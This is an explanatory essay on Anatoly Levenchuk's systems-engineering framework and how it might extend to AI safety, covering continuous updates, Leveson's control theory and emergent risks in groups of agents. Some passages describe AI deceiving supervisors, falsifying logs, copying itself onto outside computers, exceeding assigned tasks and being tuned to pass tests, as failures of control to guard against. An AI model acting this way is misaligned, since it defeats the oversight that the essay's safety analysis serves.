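# Anatoly Levenchuk on AI risk and safety as systems engineering

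## Who is Anatoly Levenchuk, and what do they mean by systems thinking?

Anatoly Levenchuk is a Russian strategy consultant, systems engineer and teacher who describes the world as systems nested inside other systems, all interacting and changing. Systems engineering, the discipline behind that description, developed around things too large for any one specialist to understand fully, such as aircraft, radars and nuclear power stations. Systems engineers coordinate the specialists and are responsible for how the finished system behaves. Levenchuk teaches a generalised form of the discipline as "systems thinking" and applies it to organisms, companies, societies and AI as well as to machines.

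The framework is relevant to alignment and existential risk, two problems that writers on AI safety usually approach with other methods. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some researchers think advanced AI poses such a risk.

### Career

Levenchuk began consulting in the late 1980s, according to *ABOUT US*, the web page of TechInvestLab, a firm in which Levenchuk and Victor Agroskin are partners. The early clients came from Russia's new financial markets. *Anatoly Levenchuk*, a profile on the site of Ontolog Forum, a community of ontology specialists, lists several national firsts from those years, including some of the first public share offerings and, in 1994, the first commercial website about the securities market. Levenchuk then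 worked on power-sector restructuring, and later was the architect of the E-government Russia project from 2003 to 2005.

From 2008 to 2011, Levenchuk was principal consultant for the systems engineering reform in Russia's nuclear industry. TechInvestLab lists Rosenergoatom, which operates the country's nuclear power stations, as a client. The industry also influenced Levenchuk's course, which uses a nuclear plant as its example of something that no single company can build. Levenchuk also founded the Russian chapter of INCOSE, the international systems engineering society, served two years as its president, and then became its research director.

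From about 2012, Levenchuk mainly taught, first at Russian universities and then at Aisystant, a school for engineers and managers where Levenchuk is scientific director. Levenchuk has also written textbooks on systems thinking, systems engineering, management and methodology. Most of these biographical details come from organisations Levenchuk has ties to. In Psybertron's *Definition as a Coffin?*, an outside engineer who had practised systems engineering informally over a career credits Levenchuk and Agroskin with making it explicit.

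### The writings as evidence

Most of Levenchuk's writing is in Russian, and some forms of it are better evidence of a considered view than others.

The blog, whose title translates as "Laboratory Log", has run for about two decades and mixes essays with quick reactions. In *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* (roughly, "The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my beloved self"), Levenchuk pastes in an AI model's flattering description, wonders where the model found it all, and remarks that the part about being an "educator" will soon get lost after various rebrandings. A post like that records a mood that day rather than a doctrine.

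The course texts are more deliberate. Aisystant's *Introduction* to the "Systems Thinking" course counts nine rewritings since 2014, with a book version in February 2018. Some revisions were major. In May 2023, for example, Levenchuk forbade students to treat a process as a system, so the word "dance" became taboo because the system is the dancer and dancing is what the dancer does. Each edition therefore shows what Levenchuk was prepared to teach at the time, which may differ from the previous edition. The English versions are also rough translations from Russian, in which the hands of a clock become "arrows" and computer hardware becomes "iron", so they are better evidence of Levenchuk's claims than of the exact wording.

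Aisystant publishes two courses with similar names. Tseren Tserenov, Aisystant's founder and managing partner, wrote "Introduction to Systems Thinking", according to Aisystant's *Preface* to that course. Levenchuk wrote the longer course, "Systems Thinking". Its introduction gives Levenchuk's blog as the author's own, and several of its passages match, almost sentence for sentence, a paper that Levenchuk signed. Levenchuk also thanks at length the colleagues and students who contributed to the course.

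That paper is *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (2023). An ontology here is an explicit scheme of the kinds of thing in a subject and how they relate. The paper started as a message to a mailing list, *Towards the ontology of third generation systems approach* (2022), in which Levenchuk apologised that the references were "not in very academic manner". A blog version has much the same text. Most of the message's argument remained in the paper eleven months later, which is some reason to treat it as settled opinion, and as the fullest short statement of the framework in English. The paper does not discuss AI safety.

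Since 2025, Levenchuk has also published a different kind of text, the *First Principles Framework*, a long specification for organising the reasoning of people and AI agents on a shared project. Its September 2025 version credits "LLM assistance", and its July 2026 version credits "AI-agent assistance". Levenchuk describes its status as "eternal alpha". By putting their name on it, Levenchuk endorses the content, but any given phrase may have come from a language model, and the next version may drop it.

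### System, emergence and constructor

For Levenchuk, a system is a physical whole whose interacting parts give it properties that the parts lack. The appearance of such a property is called emergence. Levenchuk's standard example is a mechanical clock, which shows the time once its parts are in place and moving. The gears, spring, hands and case do not show the time on their own, and neither does the house that contains the clock.

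The last step is odd because anyone in the house can look at the clock. Aisystant's *Emergence and metasystem transition*, the course page with the fullest version of the example, explains that the time display is still available in the room and makes it more convenient to live in, but the room as a whole has other properties, such as good lighting or being easy to walk through. Each step from parts to whole adds new properties and drops old ones. A system level is a position in this nesting. Chips, computers and data centres, for example, are at three successive levels.

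Levels matter to Levenchuk because they divide up work. Someone hanging a clock cares whether the dial is legible from across the room. The assembler wants the clock to keep accurate time, the gear-cutter wants durable gears, and the metals specialist considers how much the parts expand when heated. These people use different vocabularies and need different training, but they still have to talk to one another because a poor alloy will eventually affect how well the clock works.

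Levenchuk readily admits that where one level stops and another begins is partly a matter of choice. A carburettor can be treated as part of the car, the fuel system or the engine, and the engineers on each project have to agree on which. Some answers are useless even when they are true. A cow has a tail and belongs to a herd, so in strict logic the herd has a tail, but nobody can do anything with the tail of a herd. Levenchuk treats "the piston is part of the car" the same way. Anyone who wants to understand how the car moves should think about the engine as a whole before looking at its parts.

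Levenchuk uses emergence in a modest sense, to direct attention to the level at which somebody can explain or change a behaviour. Levenchuk concedes that, formally, a car brakes through the interaction of materials and even of molecules, and adds that systems thinking "is not mathematical thinking". But calling a property emergent does not explain how it arises, and the clock example gives no method for predicting which new properties will appear when someone connects a new set of parts. Unlike clockmakers, builders of less familiar systems may not know in advance what they want the assembly to do.

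The word "physical" in the definition restricts what counts as a system, but Levenchuk's texts differ on how strictly. Aisystant's *Not all systems are called systems* excludes numbers, sets and descriptions because they occupy no space and cannot act on one another. In the 2023 paper, Levenchuk draws on the philosopher Kit Fine to allow talk of abstract systems, provided that the interaction takes place inside a physical computer (a brain counts) that works on the abstract parts. Both positions put the actual interaction in hardware. Either would suggest that a stored file of AI model weights does nothing by itself, and that the thing to study is the running computer, along with the tools and people it interacts with.

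Levenchuk defines a constructor as a physical device that stays stable while it repeatedly performs some operation on its surroundings, such as making or changing another system. The idea comes from constructor theory, a programme in physics that David Deutsch proposed. A constructor does not need a mind, so a catalyst molecule qualifies, as do robots and human beings.

Constructors form chains. In an example from Aisystant's *Emergence and division of labor*, a founder creates a company, the company creates a machine, and the machine creates a part. The machine is both the company's product and the part's constructor, so "constructor" names a relation as much as a kind of object. (Levenchuk also uses the term "enabling system", and the English course pages often use "creator".) An AI model that writes software fits the same pattern, since a company creates the model and the model creates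 a program.

### Three generations of systems thinking

Levenchuk arranges the history of the field into three generations, each of which keeps the achievements of the one before.

The first generation, from the 1940s, studied a system at work in its environment. Levenchuk traces it to the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who extended ideas about organisms into a general theory of systems. Its lasting lesson is that the same object can be divided into parts in more than one way. Scissors consist of a cutting unit and a handle for the person using them, but of two halves and a screw for the factory, and neither half is the handle or the cutting unit. People who picture only the factory's parts, as in an exploded diagram, lose sight of what happens when the object is in use. Aisystant's *Second and third generation of the systemic approach* criticises this generation for assuming that a system's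 purpose is obvious, for example that everyone knows what an aeroplane is for.

The second generation took shape between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when systems thinkers turned from organisms to engineered things. Other systems have to make engineered things such as aeroplanes, and they make them for people whose concerns differ, so those people negotiate the purpose of a large project. Levenchuk gives much of the credit to the British systems theorist Peter Checkland, and international engineering standards later fixed the vocabulary. Early versions counted only the people who could affect a project, such as paying customers. Later versions added the people whom the project affects, and Levenchuk's course names victims alongside users. This addition is probably the most useful step in the whole history for questions of safety, because it makes a bystander's injury part of the description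 of the system.

The third generation adds a system that keeps evolving. Engineers keep changing a design, version after version, rather than finishing it and handing it over. Levenchuk calls this process techno-evolution. "Third generation" is Levenchuk's own label for a group of recent ideas from software engineering, physics and biology. The paper presents combining these ideas as work still to do, and its conclusion lists what a third-generation ontology *should* contain. Tserenov's summary for beginners, Aisystant's *Systems Approach 3.0*, sounds more settled. It dates the relevant work to the 2020s and reduces it to a few principles, including continuous development and the use of the same reasoning at every scale.

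Another of those principles is that the human individual should not be at the centre. In the course, Levenchuk uses "agents" to mean people, AI systems and organisations that contain both, and treats the differences between them as matters of degree, for instance in memory or the ability to plan. Levenchuk argues that a theory which treats humans as the only real agents will explain the world badly once AI agents are at work in it, and complains that "arbitrarily drawn ethical statements" have begun to replace science in such discussions. Levenchuk says on the same page that this change will make discussion of AI ethics more productive, but gives no worked example, so the claim rests on the general argument about agents.

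## How does safety fit into the life cycle of an AI system?

Levenchuk does not appear to have published anything directly about AI safety as an engineering matter. The 2022 message and the 2023 paper describe how engineered things develop, mostly with examples from software and rockets. The closest remark, on Aisystant's course page *From the system-of-interest through the methodology to the role of the creator*, is that people and AI agents can learn a new behaviour without any change to their hardware. Any account of AI safety in Levenchuk's terms is therefore an extension of the general framework. The most useful part for this purpose is its view of the life cycle as the work that people do on a system from conception through use to retirement.

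### From one pass to continuous development

Systems engineers used to draw the life cycle as a "waterfall". Someone conceives the system, and then engineers design it, build it, test it, hand it over for operation and eventually decommission it. The project goes through these stages once, in order. According to Aisystant's *System life cycle 1.0*, engineers in this scheme worked to meet requirements rather than test hypotheses. They could build prototypes, but only as steps towards a final version.

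Levenchuk complains that this life cycle is neither a life nor a cycle. An organism grows and reproduces by its own activity, whereas other systems do all the work on a machine, and the machine goes through the sequence only once. The larger complaint is that the waterfall treats creation as a single event, when in practice people keep changing a system after its launch. According to Aisystant's *Chains of creation*, the team continues to choose new features, design and produce them, justify the claim that the system will succeed with them, and fit them into the running system.

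Levenchuk's alternative is "continuous everything", a phrase from software engineering for development with no planned end. Rocket builders already work this way to some extent. They test the next version of an engine before the current one has flown, and each new rocket has an improved design.

The change matters for safety because test results apply to a particular version. Aisystant's *Operation/run-time as a separate stage of the life cycle* distinguishes repair, which keeps a system's structure and functions the same, from modernisation, which changes some of them, and equates "continuous everything" with continuous modernisation. Safety test results for a pump are still informative after a repair, but after a modernisation someone has to work out which of them still hold. An AI company may change the model, its standing instructions and the tools it can use while keeping the product's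 name, so customers may not know that earlier test results might no longer hold.

### The memome and the three time scales

Levenchuk calls an artifact's stored design information its memome, by analogy with a genome. A crab carries its genome in its own cells, but a machine's constructor usually keeps the design outside the machine, in digital files that can be copied without error. Levenchuk thinks this separation makes techno-evolution, the change of designs through successive versions, much faster than biological evolution.

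In biological evolution, a new claw is tested only when a whole crab grows with it and then lives or dies. Engineers working on an imaginary "techno-crab" can edit the claw in the design files, discard the variants that fail in simulation and replace just the claw on the real crab. Aisystant's *Relations of creation* calls such edits "smart mutations", because the people who make them try to predict how the whole system will behave. Levenchuk adds that replacing one part works especially well when the system has good modularity, meaning its parts interact as little as possible.

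An AI system's memome would presumably include its training data, code, model weights and standing instructions. Exact copying then has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a fault in the weights is present in every copy the company runs. The comparison with a crab's claw is also weaker for neural networks, since engineers did not write the weights by hand, and training that changes one behaviour can unintentionally change others. Developers may therefore have to test the whole system again to know whether a change to one part is safe.

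Levenchuk argues that engineers need to think about three time scales at once:

- **Operation:** one instance of the system is at work in its environment.
- **Construction:** a constructor makes an instance that includes one increment of new design.
- **Evolution:** the memome itself keeps changing from version to version.

For an AI agent, the time scales might be the hours it spends on a task, the weeks in which a company trains and tests one version, and the years over which versions succeed one another. Different faults show up on each scale. Someone who watches the agent at work may see it misuse a password. A tester may find that the new version lies more often than the old one. If each version gets slightly wider permissions than the last, no single step looks alarming, and only someone who compares versions over years will notice how far the permissions have grown.

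AI agents also make operation harder to separate from construction. If an agent can learn a new behaviour from an explanation, as described on Aisystant's course page, its behaviour can change during use without a new release. Tests during construction would miss that change, so somebody also has to monitor the agent in use.

### Architects and developers

Architectural characteristics, which engineers often call "-ilities", are qualities of the whole system, such as reliability, that depend on how engineers divide it into parts. In Levenchuk's account, architects maintain these qualities over the long run by dividing the system into modules that interact as little as possible, while developers try to add as many functions as they can. Aisystant's *Cultural conditioning of project roles* lists architect and developer as separate roles in both hardware and software engineering.

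Levenchuk considers the conflict between the roles productive. Developers in a hurry may take a shortcut that makes the system harder to maintain. Engineers call the accumulated repair work "technical debt". Levenchuk accepts some temporary deterioration as a result of adding functions quickly.

Aisystant's *The third generation of the systems approach* suggests a reason why this kind of conflict never ends. It draws on work by Vitaly Vanchurin, Yuri Wolf, Eugene Koonin and Mikhail Katsnelson, who describe evolution as a form of learning. In their theory, objects at different system levels have conflicting requirements, and these conflicts drive evolution from one workable compromise to another without ever reaching the best possible state. If that also holds for engineered systems, no version of an AI agent will resolve the conflict permanently. But the evidence on the page comes from physics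 and biology, so applying it to engineering teams is an analogy.

Levenchuk's passage on architects does not include safety among the qualities they protect, and Levenchuk does not conclude that they should protect it in AI systems. That conclusion would be conventional, however. *Bachelor Course Systems Engineering* (Muller, 2026) lists safety with performance and robustness as qualities the design must ensure, and lists "partitioning and interfaces" first among the means of ensuring them.

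If safety belongs on the list, somebody needs the authority to refuse or delay a feature that the developers want. How the system is divided into parts also affects safety. A company could keep an agent's permissions and activity logs outside the model, so that neither a new model nor a misbehaving one can rewrite them. Levenchuk also recommends the "inverse Conway manoeuvre", in which a company arranges its teams to match the design it wants, on the theory that products tend to end up structured like the organisations that build them. A company that wanted an independent monitor would assign it to a separate team.

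Technical debt is an imperfect model for safety, though. Slow or untidy code can usually wait for repair, but a missing safeguard may lead to harm before developers add it. If they give an agent access to customers' email before anyone has built the logs, the company can add the logs next month, but it can't recall the messages the agent has sent in the meantime.

### A year of weekly updates

Small risks add up under continuous development. In a hypothetical example that is not Levenchuk's, a company updates an AI agent every week, and each update has an independent 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of getting through 52 updates without one is 0.995⁵², or about 77%, so the chance of at least one serious fault in the year is about 23%.

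A check that catches four in five faults before release would lower the chance per update to 0.1% and the yearly chance to about 5%. But after five years of updates, the chance of at least one serious fault would be back to about 23%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the check would have to catch about 96% of faults.

These calculations assume that faults in different updates are independent, which is probably untrue of real updates because they share a development team, a training method and a set of tests. If half of all companies never introduced serious faults and the other half did so in 1% of updates, the average would still be 0.5%. The yearly chance of a serious fault across all the companies would be about 20%, slightly lower than before, but it would be zero at the careful companies and about 41% at the careless ones. A customer who knew only the average could badly misjudge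 a particular supplier.

The check may have the same problem. If the tests don't cover a kind of fault, running them every week offers no more protection against it than running them once. Developers may also adjust the agent until it passes. After enough rounds, the remaining faults will tend to be ones the tests can't detect, and the check will no longer catch four in five.

Updates that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. InfoQ, a software engineering publication, notes that in many incidents each component worked properly and the problem came from how they combined. Fifty-two updates make 1,326 possible pairs, far too many to examine one at a time. A more practical approach is to test the complete agent each week with all its earlier updates in place. This applies Levenchuk's point about emergence to testing, but it catches only combinations that cause a visible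 problem during the test.

### Leveson and the loss of control

Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, has developed a theory of system safety in which accidents are failures of control over a whole system and can happen even when no part breaks. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of its unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the engineers had failed to control how the two would interact.

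In Leveson's account, operators constrain the machine, managers constrain the operators, and regulators and courts constrain the company. Each controller needs information about what it controls, an adequate understanding of it, a sound way of deciding what to do, and some means of acting. An investigator who stops at the operator's last mistake will miss the weaknesses at higher levels.

An essay with the same title as Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies this theory to loss of control of AI. Its writer modelled such risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024 and later presented the argument at the Technical AI Safety Conference 2026. The essay examines how each controller might fail. A company that runs an agent sees its activity through logs, so false logs would hide what the agent was doing. If the agent copied itself onto outside computers, those logs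 would not record what the copy did. A regulator might get accurate reports but have too few staff to interpret them, or lobbyists might influence its decisions.

The essay's main addition to Leveson is that AI can act on its own controllers. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI system could help someone lobby its regulator, or could deceive its supervisors to pursue a goal of its own. Automated research could also weaken oversight without any deception, because a laboratory with fewer human staff has fewer potential whistleblowers. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a series of failures that may reinforce one another, even if there is some final point of no return. It doesn't estimate how likely such a series is, but it is useful for showing where a company or government should look for weaknesses.

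Leveson's hierarchy resembles Levenchuk's chains of constructors, and both lead an analyst from the AI system to the company behind it. But Levenchuk's chain shows who makes what, while Leveson's hierarchy shows who can restrain whom. This difference matters when an AI agent helps build its successor. The agent is then one of the successor's constructors, but it should remain under human supervision in the control hierarchy. If the company also lets the agent write the successor's safety tests, the agent becomes part of the successor's safety controls while still needing control itself.

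Another difficulty, Leveson notes, is that official standards can take years to develop or change and may fall behind current technology. If a system were updated weekly, the standards would be hundreds of versions behind. Leveson prefers company managers to take responsibility for safety, with governments stepping in when companies are unwilling or unable to do so.

One way managers can take that responsibility is to test a model before release. Suppose an AI company has set a release date for a new model, but alignment tests then show that it deceives users more often than its predecessor and goes beyond its assigned tasks. The managers shelve the model and release a later version instead.

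In Leveson's terms, the control loop in this hypothetical case works. The tests give the managers information about the model, and the managers have the authority to act on it despite the release date. In Levenchuk's terms, the company rejects one variant and keeps evolving the design. But one shelved model can't show how many faults the tests miss, and the weekly-update example depends on that number. A company can also still use a model internally after cancelling its release, and the model might help to build later ones.

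### Can engineers make something safe without a specification?

Safety engineers normally start with a description of what a system should do and a list of the ways it could cause harm. Both are hard to produce for a general-purpose AI model, because its developers did not write down its behaviour in advance and its users keep finding new uses for it. On this view, the engineering methods that suit bridges and pumps have little to offer for AI.

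Continuous development may make it harder to prove that a system is safe. Levenchuk takes "continuous everything" from the agile tradition, and Korolev and Kirovskii, in *MBSE and Safety Lifecycle of AI-enabled systems in transportation*, blame agile methods for part of the difficulty of proving that self-driving vehicles are safe. They argue that most developers of these vehicles work without clear descriptions of their process and so never produce the complete system description that safety analysis needs.

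Levenchuk's framework has a partial answer, since the memome is a stored description that engineers update with every version. Continuous development doesn't force a team to neglect its records. But a company can store every weight of an AI model exactly and still be unable to tell from the weights what the model will do in a new situation.

The best reply comes from Leveson, whose method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), doesn't require a full specification of behaviour. Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or the theft of customers' money. They then map who or what controls the process and ask when each control action would be dangerous, for instance if it came too late or not at all. Finally, they work out how that could happen and add constraints to prevent it. Systems engineers are still extending the method. The June 2026 issue of INCOSE's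 magazine *INSIGHT*, which was on AI, included an article on a version for operational design.

Suppose the loss is an unauthorised payment. The company can require a human to approve every transfer and enforce the rule in the bank's software, outside the model. The rule works whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, followed a criminal's instructions or had a goal of its own, so nobody has to predict which. This approach seems good for agents with narrow powers, but it is less convincing for an agent that can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, because the analysts may not think of every loss and the agent may persuade the human to approve the payment.

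Levenchuk's view of knowledge suits an incomplete list of hazards better than the waterfall model does. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating a theory as a guess that people keep until criticism or experience refutes it. Engineers could treat a list of hazards the same way, by publishing it, looking for what it leaves out and revising it after each incident. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, but the method works only if each accident leaves people able to learn from it.

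## What can go wrong when AI systems interact?

An engineer can list every hazard of a single AI agent and still miss the accidents that occur only when an agent interacts with another agent or with an inattentive supervisor. Levenchuk's idea of emergence is relevant to such accidents because it concerns properties that exist only while parts interact.

### Function and construction

Levenchuk holds that engineers must study emergent properties in a working system, because the interactions that produce them stop when the system stops. For example, scissors are built from two halves and a screw. The cutting unit is a functional part that exists only once someone has joined the halves.

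A factory inspector could approve both halves of a pair of scissors and the screw, but the assembled pair could still fold paper instead of cutting it because the screw is too loose. Even well-assembled right-handed scissors may cut badly in the left hand, because its grip tends to push the blades apart. To find that fault, a tester has to include the user in the test.

Aisystant's course page on emergence adds that parts behave differently inside a whole, as cells do inside an organ. If so, testing a part alone can mislead testers about that part and miss the properties of the whole.

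For an AI agent that pays invoices, the construction view lists the model, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to the bank. The function "decide whether to pay" may be spread across the model, a search tool and a clerk who approves each transfer. A wrong account number is only a text error when the model is tested alone, but it becomes a lost payment when the company uses the agent. After approving 200 correct requests in a row, the clerk may also stop reading them, and separate tests of the model and the clerk would not show this.

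Testing the parts is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows where a fault is. Levenchuk wants engineers to examine both the parts and the whole system. The 2023 paper also mentions digital twins, which are computer models of a particular working system. The equivalent for the invoice agent might be a copy of the office with fake accounts and real clerks.

### One theory for every scale

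Levenchuk applies the same reasoning to much larger systems, in a sequence from transistors through chips, computers and data centres to global networks. Levenchuk sees a parallel in biology, where molecules formed cells, cells formed organisms and organisms formed populations. The paper calls for a "scaleless" theory that would cover both sequences, from elementary particles to humankind.

Levenchuk wants to explain where levels come from. In the 2022 mailing-list discussion, another member recommended the philosopher Mario Bunge, who divided the world into physical, chemical, biological, technical and social systems. Levenchuk replied that they had cited Bunge regularly ten years earlier but now wanted to know which physical laws make new levels appear. Levenchuk's answer relies mainly on two bodies of work.

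One is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Anything that persists has to stay within a limited range of conditions, as a person's body temperature has to stay near 37°C. Friston describes such a thing as if it had a model of what its senses should report and acted to keep the mismatch between expectation and measurement small. It can do this by revising the model or by changing the world. Someone who feels unexpectedly cold can conclude that the heating is off, or turn it on.

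The mathematical term for the mismatch is surprise, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model. An observation with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about ten bits. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Keeping free energy low therefore keeps surprise low. The name comes from a similar formula in thermodynamics, but here it measures information rather than the capacity to do mechanical work.

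The other is David Deutsch's constructor theory. Physicists usually state a law by saying what will happen from a given starting point. Deutsch proposes to state laws by saying which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A transformation is possible if some constructor could bring it about as accurately as anyone likes and still be able to do it again.

Levenchuk treats measurement and construction as opposite directions of the same interaction. For example, a thermometer changes in response to the room, while a heater changes the room. On this view even a molecule is a "proto-agent", because it keeps its form while it responds to its surroundings and alters them. The same vocabulary could describe an AI agent, its user and the company that runs it, but that doesn't show that they behave alike.

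### The neurons that played Pong

Kagan, Kitchen, Tran and colleagues connected living brain cells to the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Levenchuk calls this experiment, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience…* (2022), one of the strongest confirmations of the free energy theory.

The researchers grew roughly 800,000 cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells to signal where the ball was. Others recorded activity in two regions, and the difference in activity moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular pulse after a hit and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss. If the cells tend to make their surroundings more predictable, they should miss less often over time.

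The team analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Mouse cells played in 101 of them and human cells in 138. The other 160 were controls, which included electrode grids without cells and cultures that got no information about the ball. The cultures that received the signals had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and the controls did not improve in the same way. In a further experiment without the feedback, the improvement disappeared. Even with feedback, the cultures played poorly and often missed.

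Much of the dispute concerned the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean that the cells responded to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. Fuat Balcı and colleagues objected in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify the words "sentience" or "intelligence", which most readers take to imply much more.

A doubt that matters more for Levenchuk's purposes is that the cultures might have improved without any model of the game. Random stimulation might have disrupted whatever connections were active before a miss, while those that led to a hit survived. The free energy principle can describe that process too, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment is good evidence that feedback can change how a culture of neurons behaves, but not evidence about molecules or societies, which it didn't test.

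### AI, groups and conflicts between levels

Levenchuk writes little about AI in the ontology texts. In the 2022 discussion, Levenchuk states that "artificial intelligence problems are not considered in the system ontology". Levenchuk considers it enough that a constructor can contain a computer, which may be an electronic machine, a mathematician's brain, or a group of people and machines running AI programs. Aisystant's *Constructivism* likewise treats people together with their computers as something that can compute. A company and its AI agents could therefore count as one constructor.

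Later in the discussion, Levenchuk proposes that humans and artificial general intelligence should attend the same schools, because both need to learn which objects deserve attention. None of these texts applies the ontology to AI risk.

The material on conflict is easier to extend. Vanchurin and colleagues, whose theory of evolution as learning Levenchuk adopts, borrow the idea of "frustration" from the physics of magnets. Suppose three magnets sit at the corners of a triangle and each tends to point the opposite way from the other two. If two of them point opposite ways, the third can't oppose both. Something similar could happen in a company where one AI agent has to minimise stock, another has to prevent shortages, and managers want to keep total costs down. Both agents might follow their instructions perfectly and still produce a cycle of overordering and cancellation.

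Levenchuk also concludes from this theory that evolution inevitably adds system levels. This would suggest that groups of AI agents will eventually form larger wholes, but the evidence comes mostly from biology.

Levenchuk's First Principles Framework (FPF) comes closest to a safety rule for groups. FPF's *MST (Sys)*, a section on how separate systems become one, describes three mistakes that engineers make when they treat a coordinated group as a collection of parts:

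- They miss hazards of the whole group, such as cascading failures, because they examine only the reliability of each part.
- They leave nobody responsible for what the group does.
- They rely on a safety case for one system after its interactions with the others have made that case invalid.

FPF's *Meta-Holon Transition (MHT)* states that once parts have formed a new whole, engineers must assess claims about that whole afresh. Its examples are drones, cloud services and teams of engineers. Ten drones need ten risk assessments, but a search-and-rescue swarm also needs one for the swarm, which might start to oscillate even if every drone works. The rule applies naturally to AI agents. Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* reaches much the same conclusion about agents built on language models, that a group of them may be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

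However, FPF counts a group of machines as a new system only if the group has a single outward interface, a new shared objective, a mechanism that steers its members, and so many interactions that it is simpler to reason about the whole. Otherwise, the group remains an "aggregate". These criteria prevent managers from claiming synergy where none exists, but they are a poor test for danger. Trading programs owned by rival firms have no common interface or objective, yet together they can still cause a market crash.

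### Two experiments with AI agents

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested directly whether a group of AI agents can have a property that its members lack. They had language models play a naming game in populations of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if not. Each agent had a record of only its last few games and wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

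The populations settled on a shared name without any central instruction. They also favoured some names over others, even when agents tested individually had shown no preference. Once a group had settled on a name, a large enough minority of agents that always gave a different one could convert the rest. The size required depended on the model.

This is a clear case of emergence in Levenchuk's sense, and a test of single agents would have missed the group's bias. The bias probably arose from how agents reacted to a history of matches and mismatches. In principle, a tester could find that tendency by giving one agent the right history, but would first need to know which histories a population produces. The population also seems to lack the outward interface and the steering mechanism that FPF requires, so an engineer following those criteria might never have assessed it as a whole. But agreeing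 on a name is harmless, and a naming game is far simpler than office work.

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested agents on more practical work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared a single agent with four ways of organising a team in 180 configurations, covering three families of language models and four sets of tasks. When agents worked in parallel without communicating, errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level. With a coordinating agent, they grew to 4.4 times that level. Interaction limited the growth in errors here, apparently because the coordinator caught some mistakes before they spread.

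The best arrangement depended on the task. A coordinator raised performance by about 81% on financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These results support Levenchuk's view that engineers must study the assembled system, since the same models performed very differently in different arrangements. But they measure success at tasks, so they don't show how often a team would do something dangerous.

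### Can a theory of everything predict anything in particular?

A theory that fits molecules, people and societies may fit them only because it specifies so little about each. Critics of the free energy principle ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that animals expect food and company, so an empty room would surprise them. That is reasonable, but it lets a theorist explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations afterwards. Someone predicting whether two AI agents would collude would still have to find out what each expects, and the principle doesn't supply that information.

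Ravi Sharma, a physicist who took part in the 2022 discussion, accepted scaleless descriptions in particle physics but could not see how to extend them to life and society. Levenchuk first replied that this was a new field and that two teams of researchers had recently made the extension. When Sharma pressed him, Levenchuk appealed to the researchers' high citation counts and wrote, "I believe their answers." That is a weak defence, especially from a follower of Popper, who held that a theory's standing depends on the criticism it has survived.

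Friston's better reply compares the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics. No experiment can refute stationary action, but physicists use it to build theories that experiments can refute. On this account, the free energy principle helps a researcher write a specific model of an AI agent, and the predictions come from that model. But if no experiment can refute the free energy principle, the Pong result can't strongly confirm it either. The result supports, at most, one particular model of how neurons learn.

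Levenchuk could also reply that the ontology was never meant for forecasting. In the same discussion, Levenchuk describes a world that is deterministic but fundamentally unpredictable, and the 2023 paper presents an ontology as a guide to which objects deserve attention. That version of the claim seems the most defensible, and two teams could test it by examining the same group of AI agents, one with Levenchuk's method and one without, to see which finds more of the faults that later appear. Levenchuk reports that several hundred people a week were learning the method but gives no such comparison.

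Kim and colleagues' study shows how well a more specific theory can predict. Using measured features of the tasks and teams, and no theory of molecules, their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. Some AI safety researchers do start from ideas close to Levenchuk's. Jan Kulveit, whose research group studies the mathematics of systems made up of humans and AIs, discusses both active inference, Friston's account of action, and agents composed of smaller agents in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024). If that approach led to predictions as specific as Kim and colleagues', the case for a scaleless theory would be much stronger.

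## What does Levenchuk say about existential risk, and how does it compare with Yudkowsky and Bostrom?

The ontology texts, the course pages and the First Principles Framework appear to contain no direct statement by Levenchuk about existential risk, superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom or calls to pause AI. He may well have discussed these subjects elsewhere on the blog.

Levenchuk comes closest to a view on existential risk in *Intelligent agents in systems*, an undated page of his Aisystant course about projects that involve people, AI systems and organisations. The page doesn't mention extinction, but it describes how agents behave when they have a goal, which is also the starting point of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments.

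Replies to Levenchuk in the 2022 discussion concern the ontology rather than AI. Mihai Nadin, who studies anticipation in living things, objected that cause and effect alone cannot explain life. Levenchuk agreed with another member, Azamat Abdoullaev, that no systems ontology can be complete, and expected later generations to replace this one.

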